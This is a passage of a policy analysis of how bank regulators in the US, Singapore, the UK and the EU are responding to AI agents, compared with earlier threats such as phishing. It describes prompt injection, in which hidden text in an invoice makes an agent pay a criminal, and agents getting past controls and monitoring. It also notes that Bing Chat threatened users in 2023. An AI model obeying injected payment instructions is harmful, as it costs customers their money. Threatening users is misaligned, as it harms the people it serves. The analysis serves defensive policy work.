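These three disclosures matter to banks because the agents got past controls even though the companies they belonged to know them better than any bank could. None of the three concerned a customer's bank account. The monitoring cases are the most worrying, because a bank that lets an agent work for hours relies on records of what the agent did.

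No bank or supervisor appears to have published a figure for customer losses caused by an agent, through prompt injection or by mistake. Small losses may well have gone uncounted, because a bank that sees a valid login and a customer complaint has little reason to record that an agent was involved.

### From excluded models to examiners' questions

On April 17, 2026, the OCC (2026), with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, replaced the 2011 US guidance on banks' use of models with guidance that leaves out AI agents. A model here is a calculation that a bank relies on for decisions, such as a credit score. The 2011 guidance expected banks to have people who had not built a model check it, challenge its assumptions and monitor its performance. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

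The new text excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". There is a reasonable case for this, since applying the old checks to such systems would have produced paperwork of doubtful value. A bank can test a credit-scoring formula on past loans because it gives the same score for the same inputs, but a language model may answer differently each time, and its supplier may update it without notice. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change.

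But the agencies withdrew the old framework without replacing it, as the *American Banker* article objected. The article predicted that examiners would still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, under the general duty to operate safely. A bank could therefore face the question without knowing what answer would satisfy the examiner. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* gives an example of what can go wrong in the meantime: an employee uses a personal AI tool on a work laptop without anyone in compliance knowing it exists.

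According to Orrick (2026), the three agencies planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents, and that information might shape later expectations. In May the Federal Reserve's Bowman said the agencies should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

Examiners did not wait. By June some discussion of AI was part of every bank examination, sources told Reuters in an article carried by The Daily Record (2026). Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, listed what the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking. They wanted to know:

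- what technical limits a bank had set on its AI systems, and whether it had a "kill switch" to shut one down;
- who had the authority to step in when a system failed, and what the backup plan was;
- whether suppliers, and the suppliers' own subcontractors, met standards like the bank's;
- whether an AI tool was using information that nobody had authorised it to see.

Regulators were "not yet being prescriptive", according to The Daily Record. Their questions are still good ones, and an examiner can check the answers to most of them, such as whether a bank can switch off its customer-service agent within a minute. By asking, supervisors also told banks what they cared about, though only privately and one bank at a time.

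According to Tolomia, JPMorgan planned to deploy agents later in the year that could work for hours without human intervention. Anand and colleagues reported that by October the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in their cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

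Banks often buy agents instead of building them, so the rules on suppliers apply. On September 11 the federal agencies proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on supplier relationships. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what service providers do when they carry out regulated banking work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). However, the *American Banker* article notes that AI suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees and that insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January. If a bank pays $300,000 a year for an agent that wrongly sends out $2 million, it can recover at most $300,000 from the supplier. The guidance does not cover a customer's own agent, because that agent is not a service provider to the bank.

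### Bulletin 2026-54

On November 4, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin with a framework to support its examiners in reviewing AI. The title is the official US term for AI, and the agency used AI to help prepare the bulletin. The framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents, since the April guidance still governs conventional models.

The OCC grouped the framework's sixteen components under six "pillars". The last column of the table applies each pillar to a hypothetical agent that refunds disputed card charges.

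| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Refund disputed charges of up to $200, and nothing else |
| Risk | What happens if its action is wrong | The bank loses up to $200 and can often reverse the refund |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorised actions | The agent cannot reach wire transfers, and an employee approves larger refunds |
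| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and answers for it | A named manager sees the number and value of refunds each day |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from a failure | Employees can switch the agent off and handle disputes by hand |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testers try to talk the agent into a false refund |

The main principle is that controls "could increase" with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. The OCC ranked risk by those consequences, how much decision-making the bank has handed to the agent, and how closely people supervise it, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft documents.

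The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, and which other systems depend on the result. If the bank raised the refund agent's limit from $200 to $20,000 and let it pay into accounts at other banks, the agent would belong in a higher tier, although its software had not changed. This method is sensible because it ties the controls to the harm a thief could do, as the FDIC did when it ranked online banking activities in the 2000s.

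Scale complicates the ranking. A wrong $200 refund is trivial, but a criminal who has learned to fool an agent could get it to pay 10,000 of them in a night, or $2 million. The OCC allows for this to some extent. It distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who watches and can intervene, and Morrison Foerster lists operating volume among the factors for choosing between them. An employee who has to approve 2,000 refunds a day will probably approve nearly all of them without reading them. For small, frequent payments, a cap on the nightly total might protect the bank better than either kind of oversight.

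The OCC suggested that banks treat an agent's permissions and its access to other tools as part of what an attacker can exploit. This is the framework's best defense against prompt injection, because a bank that cannot be sure its agent will ignore hidden instructions can at least make sure the agent has no power to carry out harmful ones.

The framework covers customers' agents in much less detail. Under operational resilience, Morrison Foerster's summary lists "external SI agents that interact through bank channels" as something a bank's plans for detecting and recovering from failures "may address". None of the sixteen components is about them. The framework gives examiners no standard for judging whether a bank should admit such agents, block them or give them their own login.

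The framework also does not bind banks on their own agents. The OCC stated that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that banks need not assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Nearly all its suggestions to banks use "may" or "could", whereas in 2005 the agencies told banks what they should do and by when.

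Banks will probably study the OCC's guide for examiners anyway. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) described it as a guide to what examiners will ask. A week later, PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reported a legal analysis that advised banks to start on their documentation. Many bankers read a requirement into the 2005 guidance that it did not contain, and they may do the same with this guide.

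However, an examiner who finds a bank unprepared will have fewer grounds for criticism than in 2005. The OCC and FDIC's rule on examination findings took effect two days before the bulletin. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* explained in August that the rule was meant to turn examiners away from process and documentation. Much of the framework concerns process and documentation, such as written purposes, lists of agents and named owners. If a bank has no list of its agents but has not lost any money, the examiner can probably make only a non-binding observation. A payment agent with no limits and no off switch would be more likely to lead to a finding, because material harm is easier to foresee.

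### The banks block outside agents

Banks responded to customers' AI agents before any supervisor did. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse AI in September 2026, and other AI companies were adding tools for managing money. In mid-October JPMorgan told investors that it would keep outside agents out of client accounts, citing the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. It would not admit outside agents until it had finished building its own tools to protect customers.

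Other banks took similar positions within days, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Citi does not let third-party agents log in or make transactions on its platforms. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it believes a person should approve any money leaving an account. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo are also blocking agents and changing their terms of service. At the end of the month, two of Canada's largest banks, RBC and BMO, confirmed bans, according to *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

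Outside agents can still see accounts at the US banks but cannot move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Citi customers can let certain data-sharing companies read their account information through a separate, read-only connection. A read-only connection limits the damage from prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to pay someone cannot make the payment. The agent can still leak the customer's balance and spending.

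A ban on agents is hard to enforce when they log in as the customer. The bank has to guess from typing speed, timing and the computer's characteristics whether an agent is logged in, and developers can make agents better at imitating people. Customers who like their agents may also hide them, and banks would know less than before. A separate login for agents, with its own spending limit and an off switch, would let banks see which payments agents made. It would also require banks to accept agents, at least for small payments.

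**Deposits.** Banks have another reason to keep agents out. Most people leave their money where it is because moving it is a nuisance, and an agent could move it for them. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. On $10,000, that is $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. According to Albu, paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

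The banks have raised this motive openly with regulators, arguing that cheap deposits fund their lending. The economist thought that widespread use of agents could affect the whole financial system. That may be true, but it concerns bank profits and credit and does not make agents less safe for the customers who use them. The security concerns are also real, since the experiments show that agents can send money to the wrong person.

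Blocking all transfers both limits a bank's liability and protects its deposits, so the October bans cannot show which matters more. What banks allow next will be better evidence. A bank mainly worried about liability should be willing to let an agent prepare a transfer to a savings account elsewhere if the customer confirms it on a phone. A bank that lets agents pay bills but refuses these confirmed transfers is probably protecting its deposits.

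### Who pays when the agent errs

US law does not mention AI agents, so lawyers have to reason from rules written for people. Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, but a transfer is generally authorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it. Under the regulation's official commentary, a customer who lends a card to a relative bears the whole loss if the relative takes out more than the customer allowed, unless the customer had already told the bank that the relative was no longer authorised.

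If the same reasoning applies to software, a customer who gives an agent a password pays for its mistakes. The table lists the likely results for a consumer, though courts have not settled any of them.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the password from the agent's maker and empties the account | The bank, apart from the customer's limited share |
| The agent misreads a bill and pays $900 instead of $90 | The customer |
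| The agent moves savings that the customer told it to leave alone | The customer, as with the relative |
| Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay a criminal | Unclear |

The last case is the hardest because both sides have a reasonable argument. A bank could argue that the customer chose the agent and gave it access, so its payments are the customer's. The customer could reply that a criminal started the payment by deceiving the software, and that the rules treat a transfer as unauthorised when a thief tricks a customer into giving up a password and then uses it. The sums could be large, because text that deceives one agent can work on every agent that runs on the same model.

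In December 2025, American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* warned that banks might not be liable for errors by a customer's authorised agent, which could leave consumers unprotected. It said the AI company might be liable instead. Customers could sue the company, but its terms of service may leave them little to claim. Businesses are in an even weaker position, because an agent with valid login details will normally pass the bank's security procedure.

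A bank's terms of service cannot take away the rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives even careless consumers. A ban on AI agents in those terms therefore gives the bank a reason to close off access, but it does not by itself make the customer liable for a thief's transfers.

Regulators have privately welcomed the October restrictions, according to Albu, while officials think the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. Bank executives had also contacted the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment. In December regulators were looking more closely at banks' liability policies for agents, including whether they were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Until regulators publish something, the largest banks are in effect setting the US rules on customers' agents,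 and they have a financial interest in the result.

### Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Singapore has gone furthest towards stating what it expects of banks that run agents. In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines on managing AI risk for all financial institutions, explicitly including generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, complexity and how much they rely on it, and apply controls to match. They would have 12 months to comply once MAS issued the final text. The content resembles the OCC's framework, but MAS addressed it to banks as a statement of its expectations, five months before the US agencies excluded agents from their guidance. The proposal does not settle who bears the loss when a customer's agent makes a wrong payment. Singapore's 2024 loss-sharing rules cover phishing, so they do not apply when an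 agent pays the wrong person without any phishing involved.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has preferred to apply its existing rules, which require firms to deliver good outcomes for customers and hold named senior managers responsible for failures. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The same month the FCA began a review of how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change retail finance. The Bank of England has concentrated on disruption to the financial system. Together with the European Central Bank, it has been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because supervisors fear that AI could cause serious harm sooner than they had thought, according to Anand and colleagues. A senior executive at a large European bank told Reuters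 of similar worries about major damage within six months.

The EU can apply DORA, which covers all technology, to banks' own agents, but its older payments law matters more for customers' agents. Since 2018, that law has let a company with the right licence start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and the bank may refuse only for good reason, such as suspected fraud. The UK kept the same system after leaving the EU. A European bank therefore could not do what the large US banks have done and keep out every outside company that wants to move customers' money, but it can turn away an unlicensed assistant that poses as the customer.

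EU rules also limit what such an assistant can do with a password alone. The code for most remote payments is tied to the payee and the amount, so if an agent tried to pay a criminal's account, the customer would see that account in the approval request and could refuse. This protection depends on the customer keeping the second factor away from the agent, and an assistant with access to the customer's text messages can read a code sent that way.

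## The delays compared

The table below gives the six dates for each of the seven threats. The dates are for the United States unless the table names another place. "Unknown" means that nobody has published a reliable date, and "none" means that no such event had become public by early December 2026.

| Threat | First demonstration | First criminal use | First large losses | First alert | First specific expectation | Compliance date |
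|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Early 1997 | Unknown, but before September 2003 | June 2004 | September 2003 | October 2005 | End of 2006 |
| Account takeover by malware | Unknown | 2004 | August 2009 | August 2009 | June 2011 | January 2012 |
| Mobile banking | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2002 | April 2016 | None |
| Text-message codes | December 2014 | 2010 (Spain) | 2012 (Europe), 2021 (US) | April 2016 | None in the US, January 2022 in Singapore | None in the US, February 2022 in Singapore |
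| Quantum computers | 1994, as a proof only | Unknown | None | Unknown | February 2024 (Singapore) | None |
| AI that finds flaws | April 2026 | Possibly October 2026 (South Korea) | None | April 2026 (UK), May 2026 (US) | None | None |
| AI agents | 2024 | Unknown | None | November 2025 (Singapore) | None in final form | None |

Several entries are judgements. The table lists the first demonstration of malware takeover as unknown because Schneier predicted the attack in 2005 but did not carry one out. It puts criminal use of texted codes before the first demonstration because criminals were stealing codes with malware on phones four years before researchers showed how to divert them through the phone network. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported unvetted AI agents in US bank accounts, but the table does not count this as criminal use because the reports showed access rather than theft.

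The US alert on AI that finds flaws came in an OCC report on May 7, 2026, 30 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The OCC wrote that AI increases the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of attacks on banks, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It recommended multifactor authentication and timely patching, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*. The alert came much faster than those on earlier threats, but the report does not count as a specific expectation because "timely" is too vague for an examiner to check.

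### The arithmetic

Only phishing has a firm date for everything needed to calculate both US delays.

| Threat | Demonstration-to-guidance delay | Loss-to-guidance delay |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Early 1997 to October 2005: more than 8½ years | June 2004 to October 2005: 16 months |
| Account takeover by malware | Unknown | August 2009 to June 2011: 22 months |
| Mobile banking | Unknown | Unknown |
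| Text-message codes, US | From December 2014: 12 years and still running | From 2021: about 5 years and still running |
| Text-message codes, Singapore | December 2014 to January 2022: 7 years and 1 month | December 2021 to January 2022: about 1 month |
| Quantum computers, Singapore | 1994 to February 2024: about 30 years | Guidance came first |
| AI that finds flaws | From April 2026: 8 months and still running | No known losses |
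| AI agents | From 2024: about 2 years or more and still running | No known losses |

The delay for AI agents depends on what counts as guidance. If Singapore's November 2025 proposal counts, the delay was 11 to 22 months, depending on when in 2024 the count begins. That would be far shorter than the delay for phishing.

The gaps between the US documents themselves are more certain, because both ends are publication dates or official deadlines:

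- **First to second guidance on logins:** August 8, 2001 to October 12, 2005 is four years and two months.
- **FDIC study to second guidance:** December 14, 2004 to October 12, 2005 is two days short of ten months.
- **Second guidance to its deadline:** October 12, 2005 to December 31, 2006 is 14 months and 19 days.
- **Second guidance to the supplement on malware:** October 12, 2005 to June 28, 2011 is five years and eight months.
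- **Supplement to the current guidance on logins:** June 28, 2011 to August 11, 2021 is ten years and six weeks.
- **Model guidance to the framework on AI:** April 17 to November 4, 2026 is 201 days, made up of 13 days in April, 184 from May to October, and 4 in November.

Each gap between the login documents was longer than the last, while criminals' methods changed faster. The 201-day gap is much shorter, but it runs from guidance that left out AI agents to a framework that sets no expectations for banks. After the OCC issued the framework, regulators had still not set any specific expectation for agents.

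### Whether effective guidance follows losses

The US login documents suggest a pattern in which early texts are general and those that change what banks do come after losses. The next table compares ten documents with this pattern.

| Document | Large losses first? | Specific? | Deadline | Published evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US login guidance, August 2001 | No | No | None | Most banks did not act |
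| Hong Kong circular, June 2004 | Only abroad | Yes | One year | About 940,000 customers registered by the end of 2005 |
| US login guidance, October 2005 | Yes | Yes | End of 2006 | 92% of more than 500 banks complied |
| Singapore letter on two-factor logins, November 2005 | Abroad | Yes | December 2006 | None |
| US supplement, June 2011 | Yes | Yes | January 2012 | None |
| US Appendix E on mobile banking, April 2016 | Not in the US | Partly | None | None |
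| US login guidance, August 2021 | Yes | Mostly not | None | None |
| Singapore measures on texts, January 2022 | Yes | Yes | Two weeks | None |
| Singapore advice on quantum computers, February 2024 | No | Partly | None | None |
| OCC framework on AI, November 2026 | No | Partly | None | Too early |

The first half of the pattern holds up fairly well. All five documents that were specific and had a deadline came after documented losses somewhere. No document issued before any losses had occurred had a deadline. Singapore's proposed guidelines on AI would be the first exception, since firms would have 12 months to comply once the text is final.

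There is much less evidence for the second half. Only three of the ten documents have any published evidence of effect, and two of those changed what banks did. Both had a deadline as well as losses behind them, while the 2001 guidance had neither, so the effect of the deadlines cannot be separated from that of the losses. The 92% figure measures whether banks changed their logins, not how much less thieves stole.

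Losses did not guarantee demanding guidance either. The 2021 guidance followed much larger thefts than the 2005 guidance did, yet it had no deadline. By then, US supervisors had become more careful about the legal status of guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, repeats that non-compliance will bring no criticism. If the agencies write all new guidance on those terms, banks' response to the 2005 guidance is a poor predictor of how they will respond to new guidance, whenever it is issued.

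Seven threats are also too few for a statistical test, and they were chosen partly with hindsight. All of them either led to thefts or still worry experts because they might. Such a list tends to omit threats that came to nothing. The weak phone protocol that the FDIC warned about in 2002, for instance, is not known to have caused any large theft, so a bank that ignored the warning probably lost nothing. A list that included every such warning would make waiting look wiser.

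### Other choices of date

The start date matters a great deal. The next table measures the phishing and malware cases in four ways.

| From | To | Phishing | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented large losses | Guidance | 16 months | 22 months |
| First alert | Guidance | 25 months | 22 months |
| First known theft | Guidance | More than 25 months | 6½ to 7½ years |
| First documented large losses | Compliance date | 30 months | 29 months |

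US supervisors were six months slower against malware than against phishing by the first measure, but three months faster by the second. The last row is the most relevant to customers, because publishing a document does not by itself make them safer. By that measure the two delays are almost equal, because the agencies took longer to write the 2011 supplement but gave banks less than half as long to comply. A difference of a few months is therefore too small to mean much.

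Measuring from the first theft instead of the first large loss can only lengthen a delay, so the guidance still follows the losses in both cases. But it also means that neither piece of login guidance was early. Identity theft victims were already reporting unauthorised electronic transfers in 2001, the year of the first guidance, and the FBI's earliest malware cases date from 2004, before the second. Measured this way, supervisors wrote in general terms while thefts were small and in specific terms once thefts were large.

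Hong Kong's delay depends on a different choice, whether to measure from local or US losses. Its 2004 circular came before any reported local losses but nine days after Gartner's estimate of US losses.

### What the loss figures leave out

Measuring any of these delays requires knowing when losses became large, and banks have seldom published that. In 2007 the FDIC wrote that press and consultants' estimates put internet fraud losses in the billions of dollars, but that it was "very difficult to know" how much of this fell on banks. It added that banks wanted to avoid bad publicity and might also be covering losses quietly to avoid the legal requirements that come with internet fraud.

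The United Kingdom has a better record of losses, because its payments industry has published yearly figures for online banking fraud going back to 2004. The table shows these figures beside the US steps, which did not apply to UK banks. The figures from 2016 onward come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which counts fraud through banking apps separately, and the earlier ones come from the industry's announcements at the time.

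| Year | UK online banking fraud (£ million) | UK mobile app fraud (£ million) | US step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 12 | Unknown | FDIC study, December |
| 2005 | 23 | Unknown | Login guidance, October |
| 2006 | 33.5 | Unknown | Deadline, end of year |
| 2007 | 22.6 | Unknown | |
| 2008 | 52.5 | Unknown | |
| 2009 | 59.7 | Unknown | Malware alert, August |
| 2010 | 46.7 | Unknown | |
| 2011 | 35.4 | Unknown | Supplement, June |
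| 2012 | 39.6 | Unknown | Compliance date, January |
| 2013 | 40.9 | Unknown | |
| 2014 | 60.4 | Unknown | |
| 2015 | Unknown | Unknown | |
| 2016 | 101.8 | 5.7 | Appendix E, April |
| 2017 | 121.2 | 6.5 | |
| 2018 | 123.0 | 7.9 | |
| 2019 | 111.8 | 15.2 | |
| 2020 | 159.7 | 21.6 | |
| 2021 | 158.3 | 25.8 | Login guidance, August |
| 2022 | 114.1 | 34.2 | |
| 2023 | 88.7 | 45.5 | |
| 2024 | 77.8 | 49.0 | |
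| 2025 | 52.6 | 43.9 | |

UK web banking fraud losses almost doubled in 2005, according to iTnews' *Web banking fraud losses double in U.K*. They rose another 44% in 2006, when recorded phishing incidents jumped from 1,713 to 14,156, according to Professional Security. Losses then fell by about a third in 2007, to £22.6 million. That figure is calculated from MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*, which gives losses of £52.5 million for 2008, an increase of 132% (52.5 ÷ 2.32 = 22.6).

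That fall came just after the US deadline, around the time American bankers were telling the FDIC that fraud was down. The guidance may not be the reason for the American decline, because losses also fell in Britain, which it did not cover. Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland had begun giving customers card readers there, and fraud on customers' online accounts dropped by 67%, according to *UK card fraud on the rise*. Phishing kept growing, from 312 incidents in the first half of 2005 to 7,224 in the first half of 2007. The British experience suggests that stronger logins reduce losses and that banks sometimes introduce them without a US-style deadline.

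UK online banking losses were £39 million in the first half of 2009, up 55% on a year earlier (Pinsent Masons, 2009). *Overall fall in fraud, but online banking losses rise* (Martin, 2010) reports losses of £59.7 million for the whole year. That leaves £20.7 million for the second half, a drop of almost half. UK losses therefore began to fall in the same six months in which US agencies published their first alerts about malware.

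By 2011 UK losses were 41% below their 2009 peak, and US banks did not have to comply with the supplement until January 2012. PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011) reports that the industry credited customers' antivirus software and banks' fraud detection systems. Blue Line Jobs' *2011 fraud losses on downward trend* (2012) reports that the industry also credited software and handheld login devices that banks had given to customers, although phishing attacks had risen by 80%. The industry had an interest in praising its own defences. But if US losses followed a similar path, anyone who compared 2009 with 2012 would credit the supplement with a fall that had mostly happened before it took effect.

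UK figures suggest that US guidance on mobile banking may have come before large losses. The US agencies published Appendix E in a year when app fraud cost UK customers and banks £5.7 million, and by 2024 the figure was more than eight times as high. If the first large losses came in 2019, when app fraud nearly doubled, the guidance was about three years early. It would then be the only finished US text on these threats published well before large losses. Nobody has published how many banks followed it.

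Online banking fraud has fallen recently partly because people bank differently, and UK Finance expects it to shrink as fewer customers use a web browser for banking. Including fraud through banking apps gives a fairer picture, and the combined losses still fell by 47%, from £181.3 million in 2020 to £96.5 million in 2025. Over the same period, losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the customer to send the money, rose from £420.7 million to £576.4 million. Some thieves may have switched from breaking into accounts to deceiving account holders. A supervisor who looked only at break-ins would miss the rise in total losses to customers and banks.

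### Problems with the UK series

The series has a break around 2014. The Global Treasurer's *UK Online Banking Fraud Losses Increase* (2015) put 2014 online losses at £60.4 million, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Online Banking Fraud Jumps 50% in 2014* put telephone banking losses at £13.9 million, for a total of £74.3 million. A year later the industry put the 2014 total for all remote banking at £98.2 million, according to Get Safe Online (2016). Banks may have found more fraud in the meantime, or the industry may have widened its definition, so part of the steep rise between 2014 and 2016 could come from how losses were counted.

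A bigger gap concerns customers whose banks refused to refund them. The industry's figures up to 2012 covered losses to banks and merchants, so they left out a loss if the bank refused a refund because it thought the customer had been careless, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* pointed out. Banks could therefore have lowered the published losses by refusing more refunds. The blog could not say how much was missing, but UK financial firms received 483,666 complaints about disputed charges in the first half of 2012.

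Many victims also never report a fraud. The National Audit Office's *Online Fraud* (2017) estimates that there were 1.9 million cyber-related fraud incidents in the year to September 2016, while the authorities recorded 623,000 frauds. Most of these probably did not involve bank logins, but the comparison suggests how much official counts can miss.

Fraud losses and case numbers can also move in opposite directions. In 2025, UK losses from app fraud fell by 10%, the first fall on record, while the number of cases rose by 21% to its highest level yet. A supervisor's view of whether mobile fraud was getting better or worse that year would depend on which measure it used.

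Finally, the published categories do not match the threats. In 2025 criminals were still obtaining one-time codes and using them to add victims' cards to digital wallets, according to UK Finance (2026). Those losses can be counted as card fraud, so the series does not show the losses from stolen codes separately. AI agents pose a harder problem because customers will probably bear many of the losses themselves, and a count of banks' losses will leave those out. The first large losses from AI agents could occur without any loss series recording them.

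## Whether demonstrations can drive rules for AI agents

By early December 2026, nobody had published a figure for money lost through AI agents with access to bank accounts, but researchers had repeatedly made agents pay the wrong person in simulations. A supervisor writing a rule for agents now would therefore have to rely on demonstrations. In the past, supervisors set specific expectations with deadlines only after real thefts, at home or abroad. Scholars of disasters and financial crises have explained why rules tend to come late, but they disagree about whether that is bad.

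### Why rules tend to follow disasters

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", sudden disasters that make officials and the public notice a problem at the same time. His 1997 book linked the attention a problem gets to the damage a disaster does and the news coverage it receives, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. Attention does not always produce good policy. Birkland (2009) wrote that disasters create pressure to "do something", and that people should ask whether officials learned the correct lessons. After September 11, 2001, the US government concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural hazards, which he considered an important reason for its failures after Hurricane Katrina.

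Electronic theft rarely produces a focusing event because it consists of many small losses that banks often cover quietly. The OCBC scam in Singapore came closer to being one, and MAS acted within about a month. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos drew attention even faster, though it involved no damage, but no standard has followed.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor John Coffee (2012) attributes the pattern to investors being a large, scattered group that usually loses to a smaller, better-funded industry. A crisis gives politicians a reason to organise investors and pass a reform. When the crisis fades, the industry regains its advantage, officials enforce the law less firmly, and legislators weaken it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee (2018) wrote that US policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012. Congress had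 even loosened the stress tests that he thought might be the most useful part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

US guidance on bank logins followed a similar curve, from the compulsory controls of 2011 to the looser text of 2021.

In the abstract of *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, so it adopts ready-made solutions that fit badly. The laws have flaws because markets keep changing, and the US system of checks and balances makes them hard to repeal. Coffee accepts that reform laws often contain flaws but says legislators usually remove them quickly. He worries more that nobody lobbies for protection against risks to the whole financial system.

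Both scholars write about acts of Congress, whereas supervisors can withdraw guidance much more easily, as the OCC did with its model guidance in April 2026. Their arguments still help show how a demonstration differs from an incident. After a theft, investigators have to reconstruct the event from whatever evidence survives. In Patco's case, clean-up software had deleted the file that would have shown how the thieves got the answers. In an experiment, the researchers wrote the hidden text themselves, so they can remove it, run the agent again and see whether it still pays the wrong account.

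A demonstration shows a supervisor how an attack works but reveals much less about how many criminals will use it or how much they will steal. Coffee's problem also remains, because a demonstration has no victims to campaign for a rule.

### Reasons to wait

US regulators had signalled that generative and agentic AI was advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, Chris Stanley wrote in American Banker in June. He added that banks still had to face the risks. In July Bowman of the Federal Reserve favoured a lighter touch for low-risk uses and said she was working with foreign regulators to emphasise innovation, Campbell reported.

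The speed at which AI changes is a good argument against rules that describe the technology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give an example in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some governments require extra safeguards for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

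A rule about payments goes out of date more slowly than a rule about a particular model. If a bank must check with the customer before paying a new account, the check works the same way whichever model the agent uses. Bryan Zhang made a related point in his foreword to the Dubai Financial Services Authority's paper, which examines what a deployed system can access and what authority it has, rather than the model alone. Waiting because AI is improving quickly also has no natural end, since the same reason will apply in 2028 if the pace continues.

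**A control can fail soon after banks install it.** Romano (2013), in *Regulating in the Dark*, warned that requirements can become inappropriate as technology changes. The login guidance is an example. Many US banks met the 2006 deadline with challenge questions and cookies, and criminals were getting past both within about three years. Bengio and colleagues say the main danger of acting too early is that ineffective measures become entrenched.

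The agencies had not prescribed challenge questions or cookies, and in 2005 they told banks to adjust their security as threats changed. Their more serious mistake was not updating the guidance until 2011. Supervisors can reduce the risk of outdated guidance by setting a date when they must retest a control.

**Many demonstrations come from companies with something to sell.** Alex Stamos dismissed Anthropic's framing of Mythos as marketing, and the company that found one agent corrupting 87% of later decisions makes tools for testing AI. Crosman (2026) reported in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* on a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. The 72% figure may be right, but banks alarmed by it are likely customers for that software.

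Commercial interests can also hide problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on how they arose. Banks have been just as reluctant to publish their fraud losses. A supervisor who ignored every interested party would have very little evidence left, so it is better to have someone without a stake repeat the test, as the US and British AI institutes did when they attacked Anthropic's model themselves.

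**False alarms cost money.** A rule against the weak phone protocol of 2002, for example, would probably have wasted banks' time. The cost of such mistakes can be put into a simple condition. Let *p* be the chance that criminals take up a demonstrated attack, *L* the losses that an early rule would prevent compared with waiting for the first thefts, and *C* the cost of complying. An early rule is worthwhile if:

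*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a rule costs banks $20 million and would prevent $100 million of losses if the attack caught on. On average, the rule saves more than it costs if *p*, the probability that the attack catches on, is above 20%. Ten such rules would cost banks $200 million. If three of the ten attacks caught on, the rules would prevent $300 million of losses. If only one did, they would prevent $100 million, half of what they cost.

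For bank attacks in general, nobody knows the probability (*p*) that a demonstration will be followed by real attacks, because nobody has kept a list of the demonstrations that weren't. So the possibility of false alarms doesn't rule out acting early, but it is a reason to prefer cheap measures.

### Reasons to act first

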